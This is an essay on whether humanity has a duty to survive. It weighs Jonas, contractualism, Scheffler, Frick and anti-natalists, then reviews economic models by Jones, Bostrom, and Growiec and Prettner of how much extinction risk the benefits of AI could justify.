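The priority of the worse forecast rests on a stricter principle. Jonas says that nobody may ever put at stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". In a passage that Chernilo quotes, he compares this with suicide. He says that an individual's right to commit suicide is open to argument and must be conceded in some circumstances, but that humanity never has such a right. Future people cannot agree to their own non-existence, and it would be almost insane to presume that they would. Jonas adds that humanity has an unconditional duty to exist, while each person's duty to exist is only conditional.

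His point about consent is weaker than it looks. If the gamble fails, there will be no future people whose consent was missing, and if it succeeds, future people will probably be glad that someone took the chance. The missing consent that matters most is that of the living, who would all be killed, and Jonas's argument is not about them. His case for the ban therefore depends on the unconditional duty, which he still has to establish.

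Jonas argues separately for the part of the ban that concerns gain. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* takes his target to be meliorism, an unlimited trust that technical progress will improve things. If the regulator refuses to license the machine, people can go on living much as they do now and look for the same cures by slower routes, but if it grants the licence and the machine fails, nobody will be left to look for them. People have so far managed without a supreme good, so it can't be necessary to risk everything to gain one.

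Gambling to avert a supreme evil is different. Suppose an asteroid is certain to destroy humanity, and the only device that could deflect it has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity instead. Humanity's existence is already at stake before anyone launches the device. The launch raises the chance of survival from zero to 90 percent, and if it goes wrong, people lose only what they would have lost anyway. By contrast, someone who gambles for a better life risks a future that people could otherwise have kept.

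The exception could easily become so broad that the rule has little effect. Few dangers are as certain as that asteroid, and any applicant can describe a profitable machine as a defence against engineered plagues. A regulator could keep the exception narrow by allowing it only when the danger is grave whether or not the applicant's project goes ahead, and when no safer remedy would work.

The ban also protects both humanity's existence and its essence, and protecting one can endanger the other. For example, a war against a would-be world tyrant might risk extinction to save human freedom. Jonas's first commandment is that there be human beings at all, which suggests that existence comes first. But a permanent tyranny would close the "horizon of possibilities" for which he wants humanity to survive.

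### From being to duty

Jonas refuses to ground the duty in a right of the unborn to exist. He thinks that rights belong to people who can respect one another's claims, and future people can do nothing for us. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021), which reconstructs his argument from the 1979 book and a later one, quotes his conclusion that the foundation must be "independent of any idea of a right". A simpler reason to agree with him is that if possible people had a right to exist, every couple who decided against another child would violate someone's rights.

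Jonas says that, strictly speaking, we are responsible to "the Idea of Man" and not to future individuals. The duty is to ensure that human beings exist, whoever they turn out to be. No one can waive this duty, since it isn't owed to any person, but Jonas must explain how we can owe a duty to an idea.

Jonas starts from the claim that anything good in itself ought to exist, simply because it is good. He then claims that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself. Even a person who denies this and seeks release from all striving has made release a purpose, and so affirms what they deny. All living things have purposes, since even the simplest organism works to keep itself alive, so nature had value before there were people to notice it. When something valuable comes within a person's power, that person acquires a duty to protect it. Humans are the only beings we know of that can take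 on such a duty, so the first thing they must protect is the existence of beings who can be responsible.

It is easy to grant that what is good in itself ought to exist, since "good in itself" means little more than that. It is harder to grant that having purposes is good in itself. Jonas's paradox applies to someone who actively pursues release, but not to someone who has ordinary purposes and merely doubts that having them is good in itself. Jonas partly concedes this. Dinneen points to an endnote in which Jonas calls the argument somewhat *ad hominem*, since it "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views.

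Jonas also argues that a world open to value is better than nothing, even if it is also open to the opposite of value. But openness to both seems to count both for and against such a world, since a lifeless planet lacks agony as well as joy.

The step from organisms to value is also doubtful. The plague bacillus works to keep itself alive, but we don't conclude that its survival is good. Jonas would have to say that its survival is good but that ours takes precedence, because only we can be responsible. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that he never explains why no other living thing could be responsible, and suspects him of dogmatic humanism. The objection makes little difference to a regulator today, since Jonas can point out that we know of no other candidates. But it matters a great deal in principle, because if other beings could bear responsibility, humanity could die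 out without responsibility disappearing from the world, and Jonas's argument would permit that.

The remaining claim is that responsible beings must ensure that there are always more of them. Duties don't usually work like this. Firefighters must put out fires, but if there were no more fires, nobody would have to keep the profession going. Jonas could reply that there will always be living things in need of a guardian. Tiarsmith notes that Jonas thought we had an obligation to preserve the great whales. But people are also the main threat to whales, and that threat would disappear if humanity did.

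In a later paper, Jonas simply says that we recognise the value of responsibility by intuition. Tiarsmith replies that, for someone who doesn't share it, an intuition has no more force than a preference.

### The newborn

Jonas also gives the example of a newborn baby, which he thinks anyone can check. He says the mere fact that it breathes obliges the people around it to take care of it, and he invites doubters to look and see. The baby has made no agreement and can give nothing in return. It is completely in the power of others, and Jonas thinks this makes them responsible for it. He calls parental care the archetype of responsibility because we have it by nature and don't need to derive it from a principle.

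*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel nothing in front of a newborn, and that even one such person would deprive Jonas's theory of universal validity. This standard is too strict, because people can be blind to duties they have. Jonas himself says that someone who can hear the newborn's call may still ignore it.

A more serious difficulty is that the baby already exists. Its parents' duty to feed it begins when it is born and doesn't include a duty to have another. The best reply on Jonas's behalf is that he uses the baby only to show that a fact can carry an "ought" with it, since a single case would refute the belief that no fact can. The duty to future humanity then has to come from his claim that responsibility must perpetuate itself, which the baby example doesn't support.

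### Facts and values

Many philosophers would reject even the single case, because they hold that no description of how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be. On their view, someone who sees the baby and concludes that it should be fed is relying on an unstated premise, that babies ought not to starve.

Jonas answers that this view assumes nature is empty of value, an idea philosophers have borrowed from natural science. If that assumption is wrong, a full description of nature will already include some values. Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* sympathetically explains his reasons for rejecting it. He argues that each of us knows from experience that purposes move our bodies. Because we are wholly products of nature, and nature makes no radical leaps, purpose must exist throughout nature to some degree. This argument is suggestive, but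 complex things often have properties that their parts lack, as water is wet even though no single molecule of it is.

Tiarsmith thinks the gap between fact and duty remains even if Jonas is right about nature. Murderers and rescuers both have purposes. The capacity to choose a purpose makes good and evil actions equally possible, so it can't be what distinguishes them, and it may be valuable only as a means to acting well. Jonas can fairly reply that he never meant it to distinguish them. His imperative is to keep moral agents in existence, and how they should behave is a question for the rest of ethics. But this reply depends on the very plausible value judgement that a world with moral agents is better than one without them. Jonas has therefore not derived a duty from a fact. He has shown what follows for people who already think it good that beings capable of acting well exist.

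Tiarsmith tries to do without that judgement. He argues that if any moral principle is objectively binding, it must also bind us to preserve the conditions it needs, including people to follow it. On his view, we can't hold that justice has supreme authority and not care whether it survives. Promises are a counterexample, because I must keep the promises I make but have no duty to make sure that people go on making them. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to act unjustly. Someone who isn't reassured by this probably values justice as a good thing to have in the world, as well as a rule to obey, and so agrees with Jonas.

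### Citizens who reject the metaphysics

The regulator will have to defend the refusal to an applicant who believes none of this. Jonas saw this problem in 1973, when he wondered whether any ethics could restrain such powers unless people recovered a sense of the sacred. He concluded that ethics would have to rely on reason, since nobody can simply choose to have religious faith. Chernilo doubts that Jonas succeeded in building such an ethics. Jonas criticised Kant's ethics for failing to move people to act, but his own appeal to nature has done little more to motivate them. Jonas also doubted that elected governments would show enough restraint.

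Jonas points out that his opponents also rely on metaphysics, since the belief that science is the only source of knowledge is not a scientific finding and can't be tested. This is a fair point, but it shows only that both sides hold untestable views, and a state needs a stronger justification to impose a burdensome ban. A more helpful defense is that people can accept a rule without agreeing on its foundation. A Christian and a utilitarian can both support a law against murder while disagreeing about why murder is wrong. Jonas himself stated his imperative as an axiom before he tried to prove it. Citizens could also adopt it without a proof, as long as enough of them had some reason of their own.

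The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017) disagreed with Jonas in *The problem of a macroethic of responsibility to the future* (1987). He looked for a foundation in the act of arguing rather than in nature, and thought this gave him a reason that nobody could refuse. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* summarises his position as saying that anyone who argues implicitly acknowledges every claim of any member of the community of people who communicate, provided rational argument can justify it. If the applicant gives the regulator reasons why other people's objections don't matter, the applicant is treating the regulator as someone who is owed reasons, and it is hard to see why everyone else who would bear the risk should be owed less.

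The argument needs two additions to support a duty that humanity survive. First, a justified claim must count regardless of when the person making it lives. Second, people can test claims only while there are people, so anyone who argues in earnest must want the community to last. In *Was gilt?* (2017), an essay in memory of both men, the philosopher Dietrich Böhler also tries to ground duties to the future in reflective dialogue.

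Apel's approach protects people who are poor today better than Jonas's does. Chernilo complains that Jonas favours the future over the present and sets no limit on what he would ask of today's poor. A programme that secured humanity's survival by letting the poor starve could satisfy Jonas's imperative, but it could not satisfy Apel, because the poor would have a justified objection. Burckhart (2012), in *Ethik der Verantwortung*, describes this as universal reciprocity, in which the interests of everyone who takes part in life must count.

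But reciprocity is an odd basis for duties to people who can't reply. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* prefers Jonas for this reason, since he doesn't have to pretend that future people are partners in a conversation. The two approaches also give different answers if everyone alive freely decides to have no children. Nobody who will ever exist objects, so it is unclear whose claim they have ignored, and they can agree to end the conversation without contradicting themselves, just as a meeting can vote to close. A follower of Apel could answer that every agreement must remain open to correction, and that this one would remove everyone who might correct it. That is a reason to put off the decision for a very long time, whereas Jonas would forbid it.

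### What "genuine" protects

The word "genuine" in the imperative is also a problem. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher complained that Jonas's idea of Man was unclear, and the examples in the 1973 essay show why this matters for regulation. Jonas worries there about governments controlling behaviour with drugs or electrodes, and about scientists redesigning human genes. He also worries about a cure for ageing, because if nobody died, there would be no room for births, and the world would lose people who see it for the first time. He says he is only raising questions, but a regulator who read "genuine" this broadly could ban a medicine for offending against the idea of Man, even if it threatened nobody's life.

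*Responsibility to Others in the Future* reads the idea of Man more narrowly, as a being that can bear responsibility, and the Center for Humans and Nature likewise holds that people's capacity to act responsibly is what must survive. This reading fits Jonas's argument, which values humans for that capacity. It would condemn a regime that drugged its subjects into permanent obedience, or a tyranny that left them no choices, without condemning a cure for ageing or favouring any particular way of life. Hard cases about how much control is too much would remain, but courts often deal with terms this open.

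### What a regulator could take from Jonas

If the whole argument succeeded, the applicant's own figure of one in a thousand would be enough for the regulator to refuse the licence, unless refusal left humanity in greater danger. The regulator would also have to fund research into what new technologies might do, and treat threats to people's capacity for choice as seriously as threats to their survival. The state would have duties beyond licensing, such as deflecting asteroids and preventing plagues that other people might start.

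Jonas's argument rests on the judgement that the existence of moral agents is good, which many people share but which he did not prove. Someone who rejects that judgement can still accept his ban on gambling with humanity's existence, for a reason that doesn't depend on his metaphysics. It is wrong to risk the lives of eight billion people without their consent for benefits they could live without. This version of the ban needs a threshold, as Jonas's does, because almost every activity carries some risk. It is also narrower, since it gives the state no duty to deflect asteroids, would lapse if everyone consented, and would allow a generation to freely choose to be the last.

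However, it protects people better in one way. Because it is based on what living people have at stake, it would also forbid gambling on a disaster that some people would survive, whereas a duty to the idea of Man would not.

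## Other grounds for the duty: the living, the unborn and shared human projects

Other philosophers have tried to explain why humanity should go on without Jonas's account of nature and without adding up welfare.

Two imaginary cases help test explanations of the duty. In the first, everyone on Earth dies painlessly in their sleep at the same moment. In the second, everyone alive freely decides to have no more children, and the last people grow old in comfort. Almost any moral theory can explain what is wrong with the first case, because billions of people lose the rest of their lives. In the second, nobody dies early and nobody objects, so if the duty still applies, the present generation can't waive it.

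### What people could reasonably reject

Under the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The objection has to concern what the principle would do to some individual. Small gains to a million people don't add up to a reason that outweighs one person's death, so an applicant seeking approval for a dangerous technology can't justify it just by increasing the number of people who would benefit.

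The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this test to four common complaints about extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argued that only the last two give anyone grounds to reject a principle, because a person who is never born loses nothing and civilisation is not someone who can object. On her view, causing extinction is wrong because of what it does to existing people, and the absence of future people is not a further wrong.

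Future people who do come to exist raise a related puzzle, which Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies affect when people meet and when they have children. Suppose the regulator licenses a machine that makes people rich for a century but slowly poisons the soil. The farmers who work that soil in 200 years would never have existed if the regulator had refused. Provided their lives are worth living, the licence has made none of them worse off, yet leaving them poisoned soil still seems wrong.

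A contractualist can reply that we don't need to know who the farmers will be. Whoever they are, they will need clean soil, and they could reject a principle that lets earlier people poison it. But this reply only works if someone will be there to need the soil, and after extinction no one will. So contractualists can defend a duty to leave later people a decent world, but they have trouble defending a duty to make sure that later people exist. Jonas was troubled by the same gap in Kant.

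Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019) that nothing in contractualism itself prevents possible people from having a claim to exist. They draw on Parfit, who thought that being alive can be good for someone even though never existing would not have been worse for them. But such a claim would also count against ordinary family planning. Contractualists compare claims one at a time, and a lifetime of good things seems to outweigh the trouble of raising a third child. To avoid a duty to have as many children as possible, defenders of these claims would need to treat them as weak, and weak claims might not outweigh a generation's wish to stop having children.

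Without such claims, a contractualist can condemn the painless extinction but not the chosen one, because a duty owed to the living is theirs to waive. But in practice they could hardly ever waive it for a dangerous machine. About a quarter of the people alive today are under fifteen, and a child can't consent to a risk of death. Parents may accept a risk for their child, as they do when they agree to an operation, but only for the child's own good. Even if every adult voted to accept the risk, the applicant would have to justify it to some two billion children.

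### Why the living need successors

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Scheffler (2012) argues that people's stake in humanity's survival goes beyond their own lives. By "afterlife" he means other people continuing to live after we die. He asks us to imagine that we will live a normal span but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. Few of us would dismiss this because we wouldn't be there to see it, or weigh the joys and suffering the asteroid would prevent to decide whether the news was good or bad. Many projects would also start to look pointless. Cancer researchers, for example, would have much less reason to continue, since their work can take decades and is worthwhile mainly because it will help future patients.

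In that story the people we love die early, and that alone might explain our horror. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where, much as in Schell's sterilisation disaster, nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. James's characters sink into apathy, and the British government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex. Scheffler finds the general picture plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people who knew nobody would come after them would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. He allows that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would probably still matter a good deal. He also points out that everyone now alive will be dead before long, and no government treats this as an emergency. If universal infertility would be an emergency, then in some ways we care more about whether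 strangers are born than about our own survival.

Scheffler argues that well-programmed robot carers wouldn't reconcile people to the end of humanity. He is replying to the cynical objection that the last generation merely fears growing old with nobody to look after it. His claim is a guess, as he admits such conjectures must be, but it is believable.

Scheffler's example of a drug suggests that the people in the first case, who die in their sleep tonight, suffer this loss even though they never learn that they were the last. Suppose we knew that humanity was ending, and someone offered us a drug that would make us believe it would go on. We wouldn't think the drug was as good as having real successors, so we seem to believe that the value of our work depends on people actually following us. If so, a cancer researcher who died tonight would lose much of the point of her work as well as the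 rest of her life.

The chosen extinction is harder for Scheffler. If people willingly stop having children, presumably they no longer care about successors, or they care more about something else. Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Such reasons lapse when the attachments do. Scheffler could reply that people who chose to be the last would be mistaken about their own lives, which would lose value whether or not they noticed. But then they would be acting unwisely rather than wronging anybody, and adults can usually waive protection against their own unwise choices.

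Greaves, reviewing Scheffler's later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), doubts that he has found an independent ground. The book lists reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. Scheffler says that we love humanity and value things, such as singing and friendship, that would vanish with it. Greaves grants that this shows we care about future people, but asks why we should. On interest, Greaves objects that it would be grotesque to protect quadrillions of future lives so that people today can feel better about their own. Scheffler rejects that reading and says that we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that the interest then adds nothing to the fact that they matter.

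A legislature needn't prove that citizens should care about something before protecting it. States protect graves and national parks because citizens do care about them. Scheffler's argument gives a state a similar reason to protect humanity's future, and it may persuade people who feel little sympathy for the unborn. But the state couldn't use it to hold citizens to the duty if they stopped caring.

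### Humanity as something worth keeping

Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. The first is that more happy people will live if it does. This reason conflicts with the common view that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create more happy people. On that view, adding someone with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality.

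Frick discusses an objection to this intuition by the philosopher John Broome. A world with a very happy extra child is better than a world in which the same child is only moderately happy, so the two can't both be exactly as good as a world without the child. "Neither better nor worse" must therefore mean something looser than "equal". But then a policy that harms the living a little may no longer count as worse than doing nothing if it also adds some happy people, because adding them makes the outcomes harder to compare. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, since it can cancel out real losses. A contractualist can avoid the problem by not ranking outcomes at all, but a regulator who uses the economist's sum still has to rank them, even if the sum leaves out the unborn.

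Frick's other reason is that humanity has final value, which means it is valuable for its own sake, like a natural wonder, a great work of art or a culture. The right response to something with that sort of value is to look after it. Someone who loves tigers wants the species to survive in good health, but needn't want as many tigers as the forests can hold. In the same way, Frick's reason supports keeping humanity going, but not preferring ten billion people to one billion.

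This argument works only if humanity is something more than the people now alive. The article *'Humanity'* observes that the word, used in this way, seems to refer almost to a corporate entity independent of its members. Humanity's boundaries are also uncertain. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that if the aim is to conserve something valuable, it is natural to define humanity by its likeness to people alive today, so radically altered descendants wouldn't count. A regulator who adopted that definition would have to treat humanity's gradual replacement by very different minds as a loss, even if those minds were happy.

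Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, asks how much this extra value should count. Suppose a future contains a billion lives, each worth either +1 or −1 unit, and humanity's existence is worth another 1,000 units in itself. Survival is then better than extinction even if there are 900 more bad lives than good ones, since −900 + 1,000 = +100. Fanciullo finds it implausible that humanity's own value could make up for the badness of its members' lives in this way. A defender could refuse to count the 1,000 units unless good lives outnumber bad ones, but then a slight improvement in a single life could add all 1,000 at once. Fanciullo thinks any such restriction would be arbitrary.

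*Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) argues that the objection is a problem for views on which humanity is valuable unconditionally, but that many views on which its value depends on certain conditions can avoid it. For instance, humanity's value might rise gradually from zero as good lives come to outnumber bad ones, so that no single life makes a large difference. Such a condition fits Frick's view, since he already grants that the reason to preserve humanity gives way if future lives would not be worth living. This condition makes his duty weaker than Jonas's, which has none.

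On Frick's view, something irreplaceable is lost in both test cases even if everyone agrees to it, just as a cathedral wouldn't become worthless because a town voted unanimously to demolish it. But in the second case, the reason to preserve humanity conflicts with each person's freedom not to have children. Few people would accept that a woman had to bear a child because too few others had. A government could offer money and childcare, but if nobody accepted, it would have to let humanity end. Refusing to license a dangerous machine doesn't force anyone to become a parent, so even if everyone alive voted to accept the one-in-a-thousand risk, a regulator who agreed with Frick would still have a reason to refuse.

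### Rational beings and what they inherit

Kant's rule against treating people merely as means protects their humanity, by which he meant the capacity to reason and choose ends. Killing everyone in their sleep would clearly violate this rule. But Kant described rational beings as ends that we must never act against, and did not tell us to produce more of them. Miller (2021) concluded that Kant's work doesn't systematically support anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong, over the opposite view.

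Kant's ethics limits what people may agree to. He thought we must respect humanity in ourselves as well as in others, and that suicide is therefore wrong. On this view, it would be wrong for everyone to agree to die together, but not for everyone to agree to have no children. A Kantian regulator could refuse to let people give up their lives for money, even if they all wanted to. It is less clear whether people may risk death to save their own lives. Kant asked whether someone may be inoculated against smallpox, since inoculation could itself be fatal in his day, and left the question open.

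A bolder Kantian might say that rational activity ought to continue. The philosopher Owen Clifton regretfully rejects this idea in a paper whose abstract Queen's University has posted. He argues that our reason to help people become rational, for example by teaching them, gives us no reason to create rational people. He adds that a dystopia might contain more reasoning than a utopia.

Trusteeship looks more promising as a ground for the duty, but it doesn't require that future beneficiaries ever exist. A trustee holds property for the benefit of others. In English law, adult beneficiaries who all agree can generally end a trust and divide the property, but they can't do so by themselves if people not yet born have a share in it. If the living hold the Earth in trust for the unborn, this rule seems to prevent them from ending the trust, since nobody can obtain the consent of the unborn. But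 if a family has no more children, the share set aside for them goes to someone else, and no one has been cheated. The living can likewise end the trust by ensuring that no one else is born.

A defender of the duty can instead appeal to the past people who handed things down to us. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) summarises Scheffler's idea that people who take part in a tradition can see themselves as custodians of its values. Kaczmarek and Beard go further in a later paper, which Fanciullo quotes, and argue that letting humanity end would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for later generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if the later generations exist and have lives worth living. Unlike the never-born, the dead were real people, and they can't release us from what we owe them. On this ground, both test cases are wrong and the living can't waive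 the duty.

The debt is probably not so large. Most people who made sacrifices for their descendants were thinking of children and grandchildren who have already lived. A parent who went hungry in a famine so that a daughter could eat got what they wanted when she grew up. People also died for empires that we feel no duty to preserve. We honour a sacrifice when we think its purpose was good, so the argument from the past needs something like Frick's claim that humanity is worth keeping.

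Riedener suggests that people could reach such a claim from several worldviews. He bases his own argument for preventing extinction on assumptions from Thomas Aquinas, but argues that a number of other worldviews contain them in some form. He thinks the argument is clearest when humanity would die out as a direct result of its own actions, which is the situation a regulator of technology faces.

### When preventing extinction does harm

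Other writers doubt that humanity's survival is worth securing. Murphy (2016), in *What Justifies a Future with Humans in It?*, describes anti-natalists who recommend that humanity bring itself to an end because pain and suffering outweigh the value of any possible life. One of them, David Benatar, thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life at all. Mogensen reports Todd May's argument that people torment so many animals, and are so likely to continue, that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. Handfield expects that our descendants will eventually face a conflict between attachments that favour living on and an impartial duty to end the species.

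Writers who hold these views could welcome the second test case, but their views don't support the first, because an argument against creating new people doesn't justify killing people who are already alive.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, makes a more practical objection that doesn't depend on extinction being good. He begins by arguing that exposing people to risk is harder to justify when they haven't consented and someone else benefits, especially when the benefit is "pure", meaning that it doesn't relieve anything bad. A driver taking a badly injured person to hospital may be a little less careful than usual, even though this puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk, but may not do so merely to make someone's pleasure more intense.

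If a measure's only purpose is to ensure that happy people will exist in the distant future, it gives those people a pure benefit, because they would lack nothing if they never existed. But a long future may also contain people whose lives are unbearable, and who never agreed to take that risk for the sake of the others. Knutsson is most concerned about suffering on a scale far beyond anything the Earth has seen, which becomes more likely if people gain the power to create vast numbers of new beings. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least not increase it. Preventing wars, for example, meets this condition.

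His argument applies most directly to refuges and space colonies built to keep the species going after most people have died. It is weaker against vaccines or refusing a licence, because these protect living people from death as well as making a long future more likely.

Contractualists can accept much of this. Although someone who is never born has no complaint, someone born into a life of torment has a very strong one and could reject a survival plan likely to produce such lives. Kaczmarek and Beard also require future lives to be worth living. The objection applies more strongly to Jonas's duty, because he wanted humanity to continue even through persistent misery.

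The difficult case is a future in which most lives are good and some are terrible. Knutsson would still call it a disaster if the severe suffering were vast enough. Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* sets out an argument that some suffering is so severe that no amount of wellbeing elsewhere can make up for it. But if nobody could ever risk extreme suffering for the sake of a pure benefit to others, having children would usually be wrong, since any child might end up in agony. Knutsson's rule is milder, because he treats the risk as something that counts morally against an act and needs a good justification. A regulator who accepted this rule could still refuse the licence, but would find it harder to justify funding an underground colony whose residents could never leave, because children born there would have to live in confinement to keep the species going.

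## Whether benefits to living people can justify a risk of extinction

Knutsson's rule is strictest about benefits that don't relieve anything bad. An applicant who promises to cure cancer or slow ageing offers something more urgent, because without the machine people will keep dying of both. Several recent models estimate how large a risk of extinction such benefits could justify. The estimates range from about one in 87,000 to 97 percent, mostly because the models differ in a few assumptions about what people would gain.

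### What extra wealth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year it runs. Both figures are illustrative. A planner who wants to maximise expected welfare must decide how many years to run it.

The planner needs to know what a year of life is worth. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American, with perhaps 40 years left, at about $10 million. That comes to $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year permanently raises consumption by 10 percent, but carries a 1 percent chance of losing all those future years, each worth six years' consumption. One percent of six is 0.06, which is less than the gain of 0.10, so the planner starts the AI. As people grow richer,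 a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption. The planner stops when the ratio reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The ratio then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before it reaches ten. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is

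1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) = 0.33

so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity.

Economists use a number, γ (gamma), to describe how fast extra consumption loses value. It is 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the one before, and the planner stops the AI after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If γ is 3, the planner stops it after 2.4 years and accepts a total risk of about 2 percent. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never starts the AI, even with logarithmic utility, because 2 percent of six is 0.12, which is more than 0.10.

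A licence is usually a single decision, so Jones's second model is closer to the regulator's problem. Here humanity faces one risk of extinction, at the moment the planner adopts the AI. If people survive, they get faster growth, and perhaps longer lives as well. These are the highest risks the planner would accept:

| γ | Growth of 10 percent a year | Unlimited wealth at once | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate |
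|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because welfare has a ceiling. If a year at today's level of consumption is worth 6 units, no amount of consumption can make it worth more than 7. Reaching that ceiling immediately would justify a risk of up to one in seven if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so the largest justifiable risk falls to one in fourteen.

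This ceiling does not apply to longer lives. The last column shows the result if AI cuts the yearly chance of death from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The planner will then accept a risk of extinction of more than one in four, because the trade is between one chance of death and another. An applicant who can credibly promise longer lives therefore has a much better case than one who promises only wealth.

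The applicant's one-in-a-thousand risk is well below every figure in the table, so the planner would grant the licence if the machine really brought such growth. But the planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten, since each individual's risk is the same. Jones points out that many people think extinction is worse, which could lower the limits in the table.

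### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts from years of life instead of wealth. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would let doctors reverse ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate people would live for around 1,400 years on average. If launching the superintelligence carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching it now gives people a longer expected life than never launching it whenever

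(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. The general formula allows for changes in how good life is as well as how long it lasts:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *q*₀ are the yearly death rate and the quality of a year of life before a successful launch, and *m*₁ and *q*₁ are the same quantities after it. If life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60 and quality stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If each year after the launch is also twice as good, the limit is 67 percent.

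Even a 33 percent chance of death is probably much more than most people would accept to gain 20 years of life. Bostrom says that few people would agree to a similar bet, a coin flip between dying immediately and doubling their remaining lifespan plus an extra year. He therefore also tries a version in which later years count for somewhat less than earlier ones. This makes the recommendations more cautious, but not dramatically.

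A regulator can also wait. In the simplest of Bostrom's timing models, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion every year, but about one person in forty dies during each year of waiting. The best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives about 19 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, people should wait a little over nine years. If research removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, waiting achieves so little that the formula favours launching at once at any risk below 69 percent. It therefore favours haste in some of the cases where researchers have made least progress.

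In more detailed versions, progress can speed up once the system exists and researchers can test it directly. The best policy is then often to move quickly until that point and pause for a few months or years before full use. The case for haste also weakens if people can live longer by other means. Bostrom gives the example of a foreseeable 90 percent fall in the rate of age-related decline. People would then lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting 10. A government that wants to refuse the licence therefore has a good reason to fund research on ageing.

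Bostrom limits these results to existing people and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could push the work to less careful builders or into military programmes. The 97 percent figure is the risk at which launching at once and never launching give the same life expectancy, and he does not say that anyone should accept a risk that high. Still, one of his tables is titled "Acceptable AI-risk", and his abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting".

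In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this part of the analysis first. This criticism concerns how politicians and AI companies might use the paper and does not affect its arithmetic. Häggström's objections about consent and about what people value weaken the argument more.

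### A much lower limit, and the price of safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious result. (The term "p(doom)" means the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, usually human extinction.) Their planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year and growth of 30 percent a year in an economy run by AI. If the AI's goals do not match human interests, everyone dies at once. The planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28 percent when γ is 1.5, which they consider realistic, and about one in 87,000 when γ is 2. The applicant's one-in-a-thousand risk is below the first limit but above the second.

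Much of the gap between these limits and Jones's comes from an assumption about how far people live above the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. The value of a year of life depends on this distance. The limits that Growiec and Prettner report imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption. Jones's figure is six, which comes from the values economists usually put on American lives. Using six instead, with everything else unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, so a regulator should not base a refusal on the lower number.

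Their estimate of the value of safety holds up better. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of six lowers this only to about 80 percent. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because income grows by 30 percent a year, so people would return to today's standard of living in about seven years.

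The same planner would accept a risk of about 45 percent if the only alternative were to have no such AI. The two results are consistent because a risky AI can be better than none and still much worse than a safe version of it. So an applicant can't defend a 10 percent risk just by showing that people would be better off with the AI than without it. If more safety work could reduce the risk, the planner would insist on it first. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and that conclusion doesn't depend on their lowest limits.

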